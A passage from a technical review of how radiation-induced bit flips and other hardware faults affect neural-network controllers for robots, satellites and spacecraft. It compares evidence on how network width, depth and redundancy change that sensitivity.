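In the one-weight formula, the robot recovers as soon as the computer restores the correct weight, however far the robot is leaning. Real motors have limits, so suppose the motor can correct at most 0.5 degrees per step. At a tilt of 10 degrees, the robot falls by 0.5 degrees per step, so even the correct controller cannot save it if it leans further than that.

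Starting from a tilt of 1 degree, the robot can no longer recover, even if the bit is corrected, after 48 steps with bit 5 flipped or 13 steps with bit 7 flipped. At 50 steps a second, the computer has about one second to repair bit 5 and about a quarter of a second to repair bit 7. SOHO's 29-minute scrubbing cycle would be far too slow. The Space Station's memory, which corrects a wrong bit within ten microseconds, would usually repair either one before the next command.

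*Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) shows the same effect with a mechanical fault. The researchers locked one of a robot's joints for a set number of steps, released it, and let the robot try to finish its task. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot succeeded, even though the joint was working again. The fault had moved the robot into positions far from those it normally passed through. Reloading a network's weights late could fail to restore control for the same reason.

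A fault that affects only one command is much easier to recover from. If the motor pushes the one-weight robot 0.5 degrees the wrong way once, only 0.05 degrees of that extra tilt remains ten steps later.

Vinter, Aidemark and colleagues had already measured this difference in 2001, in *Reducing Critical Failures for Control Algorithms Using Executable Assertions*, on a controller without a neural network. The controller kept an engine at a set speed by opening and closing the throttle between 0 and 70 degrees. It responded to the current speed error and to the sum of past errors, which it stored in a number called the state variable. In each of 9,290 runs, the researchers flipped one bit in the processor and let the controller run a simulated engine for ten seconds.

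About 74% of the flips did not affect the output, and the processor's checks detected another 21%. In the remaining 466 runs, the controller sent a wrong command to the throttle. In 89% of those runs, the engine was barely affected because the error was very small or feedback corrected it within about one step. The other 50 runs had severe errors, including 11 in which the throttle stayed fully open or fully closed until the test ended. Most of the severe errors came from flips in the state variable, which carries its error from one step to the next.

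The researchers then added a check that replaced the state variable with its previous value whenever it fell outside the throttle's range. Severe errors dropped from 11% of wrong outputs to 3%. None of the 2,372 new runs left the throttle stuck, but this is weak evidence because only about three would have at the earlier rate. The check missed wrong values within that range. In one such case, the state variable jumped from about 10 to 69 degrees, and the output took about a second to settle.

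The engine controller recalculates its state variable at every step, so feedback can gradually pull a wrong value back. A neural controller with fixed weights has no such way to correct a flipped weight. The 89% figure therefore probably overstates how many weight errors feedback would make harmless.

### Evolved networks that balance a pole

In *Multi-Objective Optimization for Size and Resilience of Spiking Neural Networks*, Dimovska, Johnston and colleagues (2020) flipped weight bits in very small spiking controllers. They evolved these networks with a program that tested a population of 100, then combined and altered them to make the next generation, changing neurons and connections as well as weights. They designed the networks for DANNA2, a digital architecture in which each connection, or synapse, has a nine-bit weight and a four-bit delay.

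The researchers wanted small networks because they use less power. Evolving for performance alone gave pole-balancing networks with an average of 9.36 hidden neurons (those between the inputs and outputs) and 32.61 synapses. Adding a penalty for hidden neurons cut these averages to 5.08 and 23.41. The penalty could lower a network's score by at most 0.1%, so it mainly affected the choice between networks that performed almost equally well. The smaller networks balanced the pole slightly longer on average, for 297.5 of a possible 300 seconds, compared with 292.2 for the larger ones.

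Dimovska and colleagues tested ten of the small networks, picked at random. In each they chose one synapse, flipped the eighth bit of its weight, and measured how long the altered network balanced the pole. They did this 100 times per network, then repeated it with two, three, four and five synapses at once. Of the 5,000 altered networks (10 × 100 × 5), 35.3% balanced the pole for less than 50 seconds, and many had a balancing time of zero.

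In the same test on networks that classify satellite radio signals, almost 7% of the altered networks scored below 60% accuracy, whereas all the intact ones had scored above it. The radio networks had about 123 synapses each, so flips in up to five synapses damaged a far smaller share of the network. This may be why they seem much less sensitive to flips.

If each flip is fatal or harmless regardless of the others, the pole-balancing networks' failure rate of 35.3% over one to five flips means that roughly 14% of single flips are fatal, or about three of a network's 23 synapses. The same calculation for the radio networks gives 2.4%, or about three of 123 synapses. Both kinds of network may therefore have had a similar number of critical synapses, which random flips hit less often in the larger radio networks. The tasks and failure thresholds differ too much for this to be evidence about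 size itself.

### Including flipped copies in the evolution

Dimovska and colleagues then changed the score that decides which networks survive. The new score, or fitness function, includes the performance of damaged copies:

F = w₁ · P · (1 − δ · H/T) + w₂ · (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

P is the performance of the intact network, H is its number of hidden neurons, and T is its total number of neurons. P₁ to Pₙ are the performances of n damaged copies. The researchers used five copies, weights w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, and δ = 0.001. In each copy, every synapse had a 10% chance of a flip in the eighth bit, so a network with 23 synapses had 2.3 wrong weights on average.

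Suppose one network balances the pole for 300 seconds when intact, and its copies manage 300, 300, 300, 10 and 5 seconds. The copies average 183 seconds, and the network scores about 242. Another network balances the pole for only 290 seconds when intact, but all its copies reach 280, so it scores 285 and is more likely to survive.

The researchers compared 20 networks evolved this way with 20 evolved only for performance and size, again flipping the eighth bit in one to five synapses. They scored resilience based on how the altered networks' balancing times compared with the optimum. The average score was twice as high for the networks evolved with bit-flipped copies. Training them took longer because the program had to evaluate five damaged copies of each network as well as the intact one.

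Evolution could make networks more resilient by selecting safer stored values, as in the change from 32 to 48 in the one-weight controller, or by adding alternative connections. Dimovska and colleagues do not report the sizes of the more resilient networks, so their results do not show which happened.

They also used the method on a second type of spiking network, which has weights between −1 and 1 and exists only in simulation. The faults were weight reductions of at most 0.05, as a drop in voltage might cause. After evolution with damaged copies, almost all of the altered pole-balancing networks kept the pole up for about 300 seconds. Many bit flips change weights much more than this, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of radiation.

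The bit-flip experiment measures radiation damage only in a limited way. It always flipped the eighth bit, and the resilient networks had evolved to withstand exactly that fault. It is unknown how they would cope with a flip in another bit, in a delay or in a neuron's threshold. Five simultaneous flips are also very unlikely in such a small memory. At the reference rate of 10⁻⁶ upsets per bit per day, the 207 weight bits of a 23-synapse network would average one flip in 13 years.

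The severity of the flip is also unclear, because the paper describes the weights in one place as signed nine-bit numbers and in another as integers from −1,024 to 1,024, which do not fit into nine bits. If the eighth bit is worth 128, flipping it changes a weight by about half of the largest positive value under the first description and by an eighth under the second.

The researchers apparently never ran the test on the larger pole-balancing networks they had evolved without a size penalty. The 35.3% failure rate therefore shows that the small networks were fragile, but not whether their size was the cause. Spiking networks trained in other ways might also have connections that respond differently to the same flips.

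### Navigation in a grid and through buildings

In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) tested networks that choose a direction of travel. In their simpler task, Grid World, the network moves a marker one cell at a time towards a goal while avoiding traps. It estimates the future reward of moving up, down, left or right and picks the move with the highest estimate. The researchers stored each weight in eight bits and measured how often the network reached the goal.

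Wan and colleagues compared a flip in a register, which lasted for one move, with a flip in memory, which affected every move. Flips lasting one move had a negligible effect, because the network could correct a wrong move with later ones. Persistent flips reduced the success rate much more. Each test consisted of 1,000 runs, which they say is enough for a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence. At success rates near 50%, the margin would be about three points, which is still small compared with the difference between the two kinds of flip.

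Bits stuck at one did much more harm to the network than bits stuck at zero. The network's memory contained about seven times as many zeros as ones, so a bit stuck at one was much more likely to be wrong than a bit stuck at zero. Some of the difference in harm therefore comes from having more wrong bits, rather than from each wrong bit doing more harm.

Wan and colleagues also flipped bits while the network was still learning. Its performance dropped sharply but recovered with more training. It needed about half as many practice runs to recover as a controller that looked up its moves in a table. A controller that keeps learning in service might repair some radiation damage in this way.

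The second task used a simulated drone that flies inside buildings with a single forward-facing camera. The drone has no destination and only has to avoid obstacles, so its score is the average distance it flies before a collision. The network is larger than a typical motor controller because it processes whole images. It also chooses among 25 fixed actions, much as a classifier chooses a class.

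Temporary flips in the camera image had the least effect, because they affected only one frame and neighbouring parts of an image contain similar information. Temporary flips in neuron outputs did more damage, and flips in the weights did more still. Wan and colleagues attribute the weights' sensitivity to the convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights to every part of the image, so one wrong weight causes errors throughout it. This explanation does not apply to a small, fully connected controller, where each weight acts on only one input per step.

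The researchers also injected faults into one layer at a time. The last layer, which directly determines the drone's action, was the most vulnerable. The first two layers were more resilient because each ends in a rectifier and a pooling step, both of which can discard errors. The pooling step keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. In Dennis and Pope's ship classifier, by contrast, the first and last layers were both weak points.

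Wan and colleagues then compared three 16-bit number formats, each with a sign bit but with a different split between whole numbers and fractions:

| Bits for whole numbers | Bits for fractions | Change from a sign flip | Distance flown with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 16 | longest |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | shorter |
| 10 | 5 | 1,024 | shorter |

Without faults, the drone flew equally well in all three formats. The format with the smallest range still covered the trained weights, and each of its high-order bits represented a smaller value, which agrees with the earlier calculation for integers.

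To limit the damage, the researchers recorded the normal range of values in each layer and widened it by 10%. When a value fell outside that range, the network skipped the calculation that used it. This doubled the success rate in Grid World and let the drone fly 39% further, while adding less than 3% to the running time.

Skipping a calculation is reasonable when a neuron has hundreds of inputs, but it can be harmful in a tiny controller. Suppose the one-weight robot had such a check, with a permitted range for k of 0 to 0.55. The check would catch the flip in bit 7 and set k to zero, but the robot would still fall, only more slowly. It would miss the flip in bit 5, which sets k to zero, because zero is within the range. It would also catch the harmless flip in bit 6 and, by setting k to zero, remove the correction and make the robot fall. Ma and Bloom also warn that limits designed for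 the internal values of classifiers can harm networks with continuous outputs.

### Spacecraft guidance with faulty weights

Guidance networks calculate a spacecraft's thrust from its position and velocity. In *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025), Rudge, Izzo and colleagues simulated one with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Its weights were stored in memristors, components whose electrical resistance the chip can set and later read. Each weight is the difference in conductance (the inverse of resistance) between two memristors.

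Memristors resist radiation well, but they can get stuck at one value or drift from the value the chip has set. This study examined those faults rather than radiation flips, but it is still relevant because both leave the network running with wrong weights.

Rudge and colleagues measured the loss as one minus the cosine similarity between the network's thrust angles and the optimal ones. Perfect agreement gives 0, and random directions would average about 1. With 10% of the devices stuck, the loss was about 0.34, equivalent to a constant error of 49 degrees in the thrust direction. Retraining with the faults in place reduced the loss to 0.086, or 24 degrees, close to the undamaged memristor network's 0.07.

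In a follow-up, Rudge, Dold and colleagues (2026), in *Memristor-based neural network accelerators for space applications*, replaced softplus, a smooth version of the rectifier, with a sine as the activation function in the hidden layers. Without faults, the sine network was much more accurate, with a loss as low as 0.01. But it began to fail when only 2% to 3% of the devices were stuck. At 10%, its loss was 1.14, worse than choosing directions at random, and retraining reduced it only to 0.87.

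The two studies do not give a fair comparison of softplus and sine because they differed in how they stored weights and how devices failed. The softplus network spread each weight over eight slices, so a stuck device spoiled only part of a weight, while the sine network stored each weight in one slice. In the earlier study, faulty devices stuck at the minimum conductance. One device in every pair should be at that level anyway, so many of the faults had no effect. In the later study, faulty devices stuck at random values.

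The 2026 study provides better evidence. Rudge and colleagues trained versions of the sine network that differed in how sharply the output responded to the input. They measured this with the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. A version with a constant of about 1 withstood drift much better than the standard version, which had a constant of about 198, but it started out less accurate. Choosing a network only for its accuracy when there are no faults may therefore produce a fragile one.

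Neither study tested whether the damaged network would bring the spacecraft to its destination. The loss compares single commands with the optimal ones and leaves out feedback. A spacecraft that steers slightly wrong may correct its course at the next step, or it may drift into a region that the training data did not cover. According to the 2025 paper, the noise in the network's commands makes the resulting flight harder to simulate.

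### Neural controllers in orbit

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, which turns a satellite to face a chosen direction. The test took place on 30 October 2025 on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. Once a second, a neural network received 39 numbers, including the satellite's rotation and pointing error, and set the torque of three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by speeding up or slowing down.

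The network had three hidden layers of 64 neurons, so it contained about 11,000 weights and biases. In seven manoeuvres with an updated version of the network, the satellite took 44 to 96 seconds to come within one degree of its target on every axis. Feedback also allowed the controller to reach its target despite faults in the wheels, which sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting.

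These flights provide almost no evidence about bit flips in the weights. The network's file is about 105 kilobytes, or 840,000 bits. At the reference rate, an unprotected copy would average 0.84 flips a day. The unsupervised experiments lasted at most 15 minutes, so the chance of a flip during an experiment was under 1%.

InnoCube has a safety system, which Djebko and colleagues call the Safety Cage, that could limit the damage from a wrong weight. It caps the torque and speed of the wheels and switches the controller off if the satellite rotates faster than 20 degrees a second about any axis. It monitors the satellite's motion rather than the weights, so a fault that only points the satellite in the wrong direction would not trigger it. Even a sustained spin about two of the axes might not trigger it, because by the satellite's published specifications, a wheel accelerated from rest to its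 speed limit would turn the body at only about 12 degrees a second.

Switching the controller off is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels collect enough power even when it tumbles. A drone in flight or a robot balancing on two wheels has no comparable safe state.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reported a similar flight in July 2026, in which a neural network controlled a small satellite's orientation without human help. The flight also included watchdog software to detect unfamiliar situations and guardrails to intervene near safety limits. Both ran in shadow mode, so they recorded how they would have responded but did not take control. The announcement does not mention bit flips.

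*Bit-Flip Sensitivity and Selective FP32 Protection for Onboard Neural Networks*, a poster from August 2026, is about bit flips in networks running inside NASA's core Flight System (cFS), a software framework for spacecraft, where a flipped weight triggers no alarm. Only the abstract is available, and it gives no failure rates.

According to the abstract, the standard cFS response to corrupted memory is to restart the affected process, which interrupts the service and discards its current data. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) therefore calls for tests of whether the system detects the error before the machine moves and whether a restart restores coherent control.

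A restart that reloads the correct weights could still cause a new problem. During the InnoCube experiments, the software calculated the satellite's orientation only by adding up rotation readings from a gyroscope. If a restart erased that running total, the network would work properly again but would no longer receive a valid orientation.

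## How width, depth and the number of weights change sensitivity

A larger controller gives particles more stored bits to hit, but each bit may matter less to the command. While flips are too rare to interact, a simple product covers both effects:

expected damage = number of bits × flip probability × average damage per flip

The bit error rate, p, is the probability that a stored bit flips. At the same p, a network ten times larger has ten times as many expected flips, so the expected damage rises unless the average damage per flip falls to a tenth or less.

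If a machine either works or crashes, its crash rate in a given orbit depends only on how many fatal bits it has, meaning bits that cause a crash when flipped. A 500-weight controller and a 5,000-weight controller with 40 fatal bits each will crash equally often in the same orbit, although a single random flip is ten times as likely to crash the smaller one. The spiking networks that balanced poles and classified radio signals may be another example, since each had roughly three critical connections despite a fivefold difference in size.

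Comparisons per flip tend to favour large networks, whereas comparisons at equal bit error rate also include the effect of the extra flips that occur in large networks. A designer may also compare networks at equal task performance, by setting the performance the machine needs and finding the smallest network that still reaches it with faults present.

Doubling the width of the hidden layers usually adds more weights, and therefore more bits, than doubling the number of layers. A controller with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four outputs has 4,864 weights. Adding two more layers of 64 raises this to 13,056. Doubling the width of the two original layers raises it to 17,920, because the number of weights between them quadruples.

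### Wider networks at the same bit error rate

Bacellar and colleagues varied the hidden layer of their FP32 networks from 64 to 1,024 neurons and found that wider networks lost accuracy faster as the bit error rate, p, rose. On handwritten digits at p = 10⁻⁵, the widest network's accuracy dropped by nearly 40%, while the narrowest remained robust. Without error correction, commercial memory in low Earth orbit, at 10⁻⁵ upsets per bit per day, would reach that bit error rate in a day. In the heart of the Van Allen belts, for which Dennis and Pope cite ten upsets per kilobyte per day, it would take about 12 minutes.

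The paper does not report how many flips each network received, but the expected numbers follow from the networks' dimensions. Each image has 784 pixels and there are ten outputs, so a network with W hidden neurons has 794W weights and W + 10 biases. The figures below are calculated from these counts, not measured in the experiment.

| | Width 64 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 50,890 | 814,090 |
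| Stored bits | 1.6 million | 26 million |
| Expected flips at p = 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 260 |
| Expected flips of a top exponent bit | 0.5 | 8 |
| Chance of no flip in a top exponent bit | 60% | 0.03% |

The network can still do better than guessing after eight flips that each produce an enormous weight, because many of these flips have no effect on a given image. About four-fifths of the pixels in a digit image are black, and if the program represents black as zero, a wrong weight on a black pixel changes nothing. If the enormous weight is negative, the rectifier outputs zero and the network loses only one neuron out of 1,024. Roughly one in ten of these flips therefore spoils the output for a given image.

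With eight dangerous flips, the chance that at least one spoils a given image is about 56%. The network still gets a tenth of the spoiled images right by luck, so the expected loss of accuracy is about 50 percentage points. The same calculation gives a loss of about 5 points for the narrow network. This crude model overestimates the measured loss in the wide network, but it reproduces the contrast between the two networks using only the number of dangerous bits.

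The digit network also seems to fail more gradually than the average over all four tasks suggests. At about the same bit error rate, the 1,024-neuron digit network still classified more than half of its images correctly, while FP32 networks with 256 hidden neurons were, on average, close to guessing. Black pixels may be part of the reason.

*Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (2017) also flipped each stored bit independently with a fixed probability, and likewise reports that more sophisticated models were more vulnerable. Size is not the only influence. Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, who built a fault-injection tool called Ares, found that fault tolerance varied by orders of magnitude between models and between types of layer.

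### Fan-in and the error in one neuron

Bacellar and colleagues instead explain the width result by the average error, which is not exactly zero. The square of this average can grow in proportion to n², where n is the fan-in, while the variance grows only in proportion to n, so the square must become the larger term in a wide enough network.

At p = 10⁻⁵, these networks are far from wide enough. Suppose that one bit in each weight causes nearly all the damage, that flipping it adds V to the weight, and that every input is 1. For a neuron with n inputs:

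variance of the error ≈ npV²

square of the average error = (npV)² = n²p²V²

The ratio of the second term to the first is np, which is 0.8% for a hidden neuron with 784 inputs and 1.0% for an output neuron with 1,024. These are upper limits, because positive and negative changes in different weights reduce the average error. For eight-bit integers the ratio can reach about 3np, but only if every weight is at the same end of its range. The two terms would be equal for a neuron with about 1/p, or 100,000, inputs.

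The experiment's design is also a problem for this explanation, because every hidden neuron had 784 inputs whatever the width of the layer. Only the ten output neurons received more inputs in the wider networks, and their weights make up 1.3% of the total. The number of dangerous exponent flips therefore better explains the faster loss of accuracy.

Eight-bit weights have no exponent, so a wider controller that uses them need not follow the same pattern. Suppose the stored integers in a neuron average zero and have a mean square of σ². The mean square of the neuron's sum is then σ²Σxᵢ². By the integer formula, the variance of the error is about 21,845pΣxᵢ². Dividing one by the other gives

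relative error variance = 21,845p / σ²

The inputs cancel out, and so does their number. With σ = 32 and p = 10⁻⁵, the result is 0.021%, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of about 1.5% of the typical sum. A neuron with eight inputs and a neuron with 800 both have this relative error, although they reach it in very different ways:

| | 8 inputs | 800 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one flipped weight bit at p = 10⁻⁵ | 0.06% | 6.2% |
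| Root-mean-square error after one random flip | 58% of the typical sum | 5.8% |
| Error after one sign-bit flip | 141% | 14% |

The neuron with 800 inputs is about a hundred times as likely to contain a fault as the neuron with eight, but each fault causes a tenth as much error. If the network can tolerate a 20% error in a neuron's sum, even a typical sign-bit flip is harmless in the larger neuron, but many flips are harmful in the smaller one. If the network's performance falls in proportion to the squared error, the expected loss is about the same for both neurons.

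This derivation assumes that the weighted inputs have mixed signs and partly cancel. If they all have the same sign, the correct sum grows in proportion to n, while the error grows only with the square root of n. A higher fan-in then lowers the relative error even at the same bit error rate.

### What each extra layer adds

An error in an early layer has to pass through the later ones, and each of those also contributes errors of its own. Bacellar and colleagues describe this with a simple recursion. Each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by λ² and adds a fresh squared error ν from its own flipped weights. After L layers, the squared error is

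e² = ν(1 − λ^(2L)) / (1 − λ²)

Here λ is the layer's gain, the factor by which it enlarges or shrinks an error. When λ is 1, the formula becomes e² = Lν. The values below are in multiples of ν.

| Layers | λ² = 0.5 | λ² = 1 | λ² = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 6 | 20.8 |

When λ² = 0.5, errors from early layers fade so quickly that adding a sixth layer hardly raises the total error, whereas at λ² = 1.5 the error grows exponentially with depth. Most small controllers have only two or three layers, so the gain matters much less for them than for a network with dozens.

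The formula gives the absolute error, but a layer that enlarges errors usually enlarges the correct signal too. Suppose each layer enlarges both by the same factor, and its own flipped weights add a squared error equal to a fraction r of the squared signal. The relative squared error after L layers is then about Lr, so it grows linearly with depth rather than exponentially. With r = 0.021%, the value for the integer neuron, six layers give a relative squared error of 0.13%, or a root-mean-square error of 3.6%, compared with 1.5% for one layer.

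In tests of networks with one to six layers, Bacellar and colleagues found that robustness fell consistently as depth increased. They attribute this to later layers amplifying errors from earlier ones. But the deeper networks also contained more weights. If every hidden layer had 256 neurons, as in their standard network, going from one hidden layer to six would increase the digit network's weights and biases from about 203,500 to 532,500. At p = 10⁻⁵, the expected number of dangerous exponent flips would rise from 2.0 to 5.3. The added layers' inputs also come from other neurons and are probably zero less often than the pixels of a digit image, so more of the flips in those layers would have an effect.

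The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of depth from the effect of size. A fairer test would compare networks with the same number of weights. For example, a controller with eight inputs and four outputs has just under 5,000 weights and biases with either two hidden layers of 64 neurons or four of 38.

Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ResNets of equal width with 20, 56, 110 and 164 layers. ResNets are image classifiers with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. The researchers searched only the first layer for the most harmful sign-bit flip, so deeper networks did not give them more bits to choose from. The worst flip did more damage in the deeper networks.

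Their explanation starts with a network without activation functions, where reversing the sign of a weight changes the output by twice the signal that passes through that weight. This change is statistically similar in early and late layers. Rectifiers make the early layers more sensitive than the late ones, because an error in an early layer spreads to many neurons and the rectifiers are unlikely to block all of it, while an error in a late layer has fewer routes to the output. In the 56-layer network, the worst sign flip in a weight lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points in the first layer, and by 6.4, 2.1 and 0.3 points in the three groups of layers that followed.

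This is good evidence that depth can make a single flip more harmful, but it concerns the worst flip, and the average flip may behave differently. The shallowest network had 20 layers, so the result is also weak evidence about the effect of adding a third layer to a two-layer controller.

### Evidence that depth can help

A Virginia Tech thesis, *Sensitivity of Feedforward Neural Networks to Harsh Computing Environments* (2018), found instead that deeper multilayer perceptrons were more robust. In these networks, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The thesis also estimated that large multilayer perceptrons could survive in low Earth orbit on commercial memory with only software error correction.

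The thesis abstract describes the faults as single bit flips in the trained parameters, but does not give the number of flips per trial, the number format, or whether larger networks received more flips. If every network received the same number of flips, the thesis and Bacellar and colleagues could both be right. A six-layer network with 2.6 times as many weights as a one-layer network could lose half as much accuracy per flip but 1.3 times as much at the same bit error rate, because more of its bits would flip. If the thesis instead used the same bit error rate for all its networks, the two results conflict directly.

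The per-flip explanation is less certain because the thesis reports that flips in convolutional networks either had no effect or reduced the network to guessing. Flips in the dangerous exponent bits produce this pattern, which suggests that the weights were stored as floating-point numbers. Extra neurons do not dilute a weight of 10³⁸, so something else, such as a bounded activation function, would have had to mask these errors in the deeper networks.

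Among three large image classifiers, the thesis found ResNet50 and InceptionV3 more robust than VGG16, and it tentatively attributes this to batch normalisation or shortcut connections. The number of flips could also explain the difference. VGG16 has about 138 million parameters and the other two have about 25 million each, so at the same bit error rate VGG16 would receive more than five times as many flips. That could make it less robust even if each flip affected all three networks equally.

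The survival estimate depends heavily on how often the software corrects the weights. In commercial memory at 10⁻⁵ upsets per bit per day, the FP32 digit network with 1,024 hidden neurons would have about eight dangerous flips a day, or one every three hours. If the software restored the weights every hour, an average of 0.34 dangerous flips would occur between corrections. The network would work normally most of the time because of these corrections, not because of its size.

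Vialatte and Leduc-Primeau (2017), in *A Study of Deep Learning Robustness Against Computation Failures*, found another case in which depth can help. They trained multilayer perceptrons on handwritten digits and, with a fixed probability, replaced each neuron's sum with a random value from its permitted range. A two-layer network was the most accurate without faults, but networks with more layers did better once this failure probability reached 5 × 10⁻⁴. Across all the networks they tested, though, the number of layers had no clear effect.

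The recursion cannot produce such an improvement, because its total error grows with every added layer whatever the value of λ. The mismatch may arise because the recursion assumes that each layer only scales incoming errors, whereas a trained layer may partly correct small ones. Vialatte and Leduc-Primeau also limited each neuron's output to between 0 and 1, so no fault could produce the enormous values that ruined the FP32 networks.

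### When spare neurons help

If a network can lose a neuron without exceeding its permitted error, it has spare capacity. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, worked out how many neurons a network can lose. Take a network with one hidden layer whose neurons output values between 0 and 1. The intact network is wrong by at most ε′, the task allows an error of ε, and the largest weight between a hidden neuron and the output is w. A neuron that stops working outputs zero, which changes the result by at most w. The number of failures the network can always tolerate is therefore at most

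(ε − ε′) / w

Suppose a motor command may be wrong by 0.10, the intact network's error ε′ is at most 0.04, and w is 0.02. The remaining permitted error is 0.06, so the network can lose any three neurons (0.06 / 0.02 = 3). If the number of neurons is halved, each remaining neuron has to contribute about twice as much, so w rises to 0.04. The error of a well-trained network is roughly inversely proportional to its number of neurons, so ε′ rises to 0.08. That leaves only 0.02 of permitted error, and losing one neuron can add 0.04. A network with the minimum number of neurons for the task tolerates no failures.

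El Mhamdi and Guerraoui extend the result to faulty connections, which are closer to flipped weights. An error in a neuron's sum changes its output by at most K times the error, where K is the steepest slope of the activation function (1/4 for the ordinary sigmoid). If the hidden weights are eight-bit integers with a scale of 0.01, a sign-bit flip changes a weight by 1.28. With an input of 1, the neuron's output changes by at most 0.32 and the command by at most 0.32 × 0.02 = 0.0064. The larger network in the example could therefore tolerate nine such flips in its hidden weights, compared with three dead neurons.

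The guarantee disappears if a neuron can output an arbitrarily large value. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that no network can then tolerate even one neuron with a wrong output, however many other neurons it has. Networks with FP32 weights and rectifiers come very close to this case. An exponent flip can make a neuron's output enormous, so even a neuron that contributes almost nothing to the task is a danger. With eight-bit weights and bounded activations, a flip in the same neuron would usually be harmless.

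In their formula for deeper networks, which resembles the recursion, each later layer multiplies the worst-case error by K, by its number of working neurons and by its largest weight. With K = 1, 64 neurons and a largest weight of 0.05, the error grows by a factor of 3.2 per layer, or about 33 over three layers. Real errors are usually much smaller, because few weights are as large as the maximum and positive and negative errors partly cancel.

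An exact answer is rarely practical to calculate. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) calculates one for small random networks by testing every possible combination of failed neurons, but a controller with 128 hidden neurons has 341,376 combinations of three alone, and each must be tested on every input. The formulas need only the network's size, its largest weights and the slope of its activation function.

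Random faults seldom hit the most important neurons, so a worst-case bound overestimates the typical damage from radiation. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) instead calculate a network's average behaviour under faults. They assume that each neuron fails independently with probability q (p in their notation) and that a failed neuron outputs zero. Their two extreme cases show when extra neurons are useful.

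Suppose each neuron in two networks of n neurons fails independently with a small probability q. The first network's output is the average of its neurons, which all output 1 unless they fail. Each failure removes 1/n of the result, so the variance of the error is about n × q × (1/n)² = q/n. The second network's output depends on only one neuron, so the variance is about q for any n. With q = 0.001 and n = 100, the first network loses 1% of its output about one time in eleven and almost never much more. The second loses its entire output one time in 1,000 and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is q in both cases, so averaging over more neurons reduces the spread of the errors but not their mean.

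A trained network probably lies between these extremes. If its hidden neurons' positive and negative contributions partly cancel, each contribution is about 1/√n of the result, and the variance is n × q × 1/n = q. Adding neurons then has no effect on the variance, just as adding inputs had no effect for the integer neuron.

| How the output depends on the n neurons | Variance of the output error |
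|---|---|
| All contribute equally, in the same direction | q/n |
| All contribute, in mixed directions that partly cancel | about q |
| One neuron does all the work | q |

When the faults are flipped weights, q depends on fan-in, the number of inputs to each neuron. A hidden neuron with eight sensor inputs and eight-bit weights has 72 bits, including its bias. At p = 10⁻⁵, the chance that it contains a flip is 0.07%, however many neurons are in its layer. Widening the first hidden layer can therefore reduce the variance if the computation is spread across the neurons. But it also gives each neuron in a second hidden layer more input weights, which makes that neuron more likely to contain a flip.

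El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the variance falls in proportion to 1/n only when each layer has about 100 neurons or more, neighbouring neurons compute similar things, and the activation function is smooth, which rules out the rectifier. Many controllers are too small to meet the first condition. Ordinary training does not necessarily make neighbouring neurons similar, although a designer can copy neurons or add a term to the training objective that encourages similarity.

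### Redundancy in larger networks

Experiments also suggest that a flip does less harm when more weights share the work. In the exhaustive tests of the ECON-T networks, a far smaller share of bits was sensitive in the largest network than in the smallest. The results of Yan and colleagues show a similar pattern. Their table lists the worst sign flip among the weights of the first layer in three image classifiers:

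| Network | Weights in first layer | Accuracy lost to worst sign flip |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | about 400 | 28.1 points |
| VGG16 | about 1,700 | 4.2 points |
| Network in Network | about 14,000 | 1.0 point |

A larger layer offers more chances to find a very harmful flip, so layer size alone should move these figures in the opposite direction. However, the three networks differ in depth and were trained on different sets of images, so the comparison is only suggestive.

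Even in a large network with many redundant weights, flipping a single bit can sometimes ruin the output. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model with eight-bit weights, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 200,000 flips per trial based on the model's dimensions. Most of the 500 trials had little effect, but in 26 of them the model's predictions of text became drastically worse. When the researchers replayed individual flips from some of the failed trials, they found single bits that caused the collapse on their own, despite the spare capacity in the rest of the network. If such bits caused all 26 failures, the model has only about 180 of them among some 680 million.

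*SANAI* (2026) compared language models of different sizes at much higher rates, with 1% to 8% of bits flipped. Without protection, models of every size did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. With an error-correcting code hidden in the weights, three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were practically unaffected even at 8%, while the two smallest deteriorated sharply. The code may have removed most of the errors, and the larger models may have been able to tolerate the few that remained. Models of this size are millions of times larger than a motor controller's network, so the comparison shows only that redundancy and error correction can work together.

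### Networks that perform the same task equally well

A designer can allow for faults by choosing a larger network than the required performance would otherwise need. Vialatte and Leduc-Primeau tested this by searching their trained networks for the smallest one that met each target error rate at each failure probability. At failure probabilities around 10⁻³, a larger network could often make up for the faults.

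They measured the extra size needed to tolerate faults by dividing the number of parameters needed without faults by the number needed with them. A value of 0.5 means the network needs twice as many parameters. For convolutional networks, the value stayed close to 1 up to a certain failure probability and then fell quickly. With a stricter accuracy target, it fell at a lower failure probability, because a network that barely meets its target can't lose any accuracy without missing it.

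Their fault model gives every neuron the same probability of failing, however many inputs it has. This favours large networks, because a neuron with more stored weights is exposed to more bit flips. However, the model is harsh in making a failed neuron output a random value, since most flips in an eight-bit weight change the sum only slightly. The researchers also trained the networks with dropout, which disables random neurons during training and may have made the networks more tolerant of failures. Each result is based on only ten random sets of faults.

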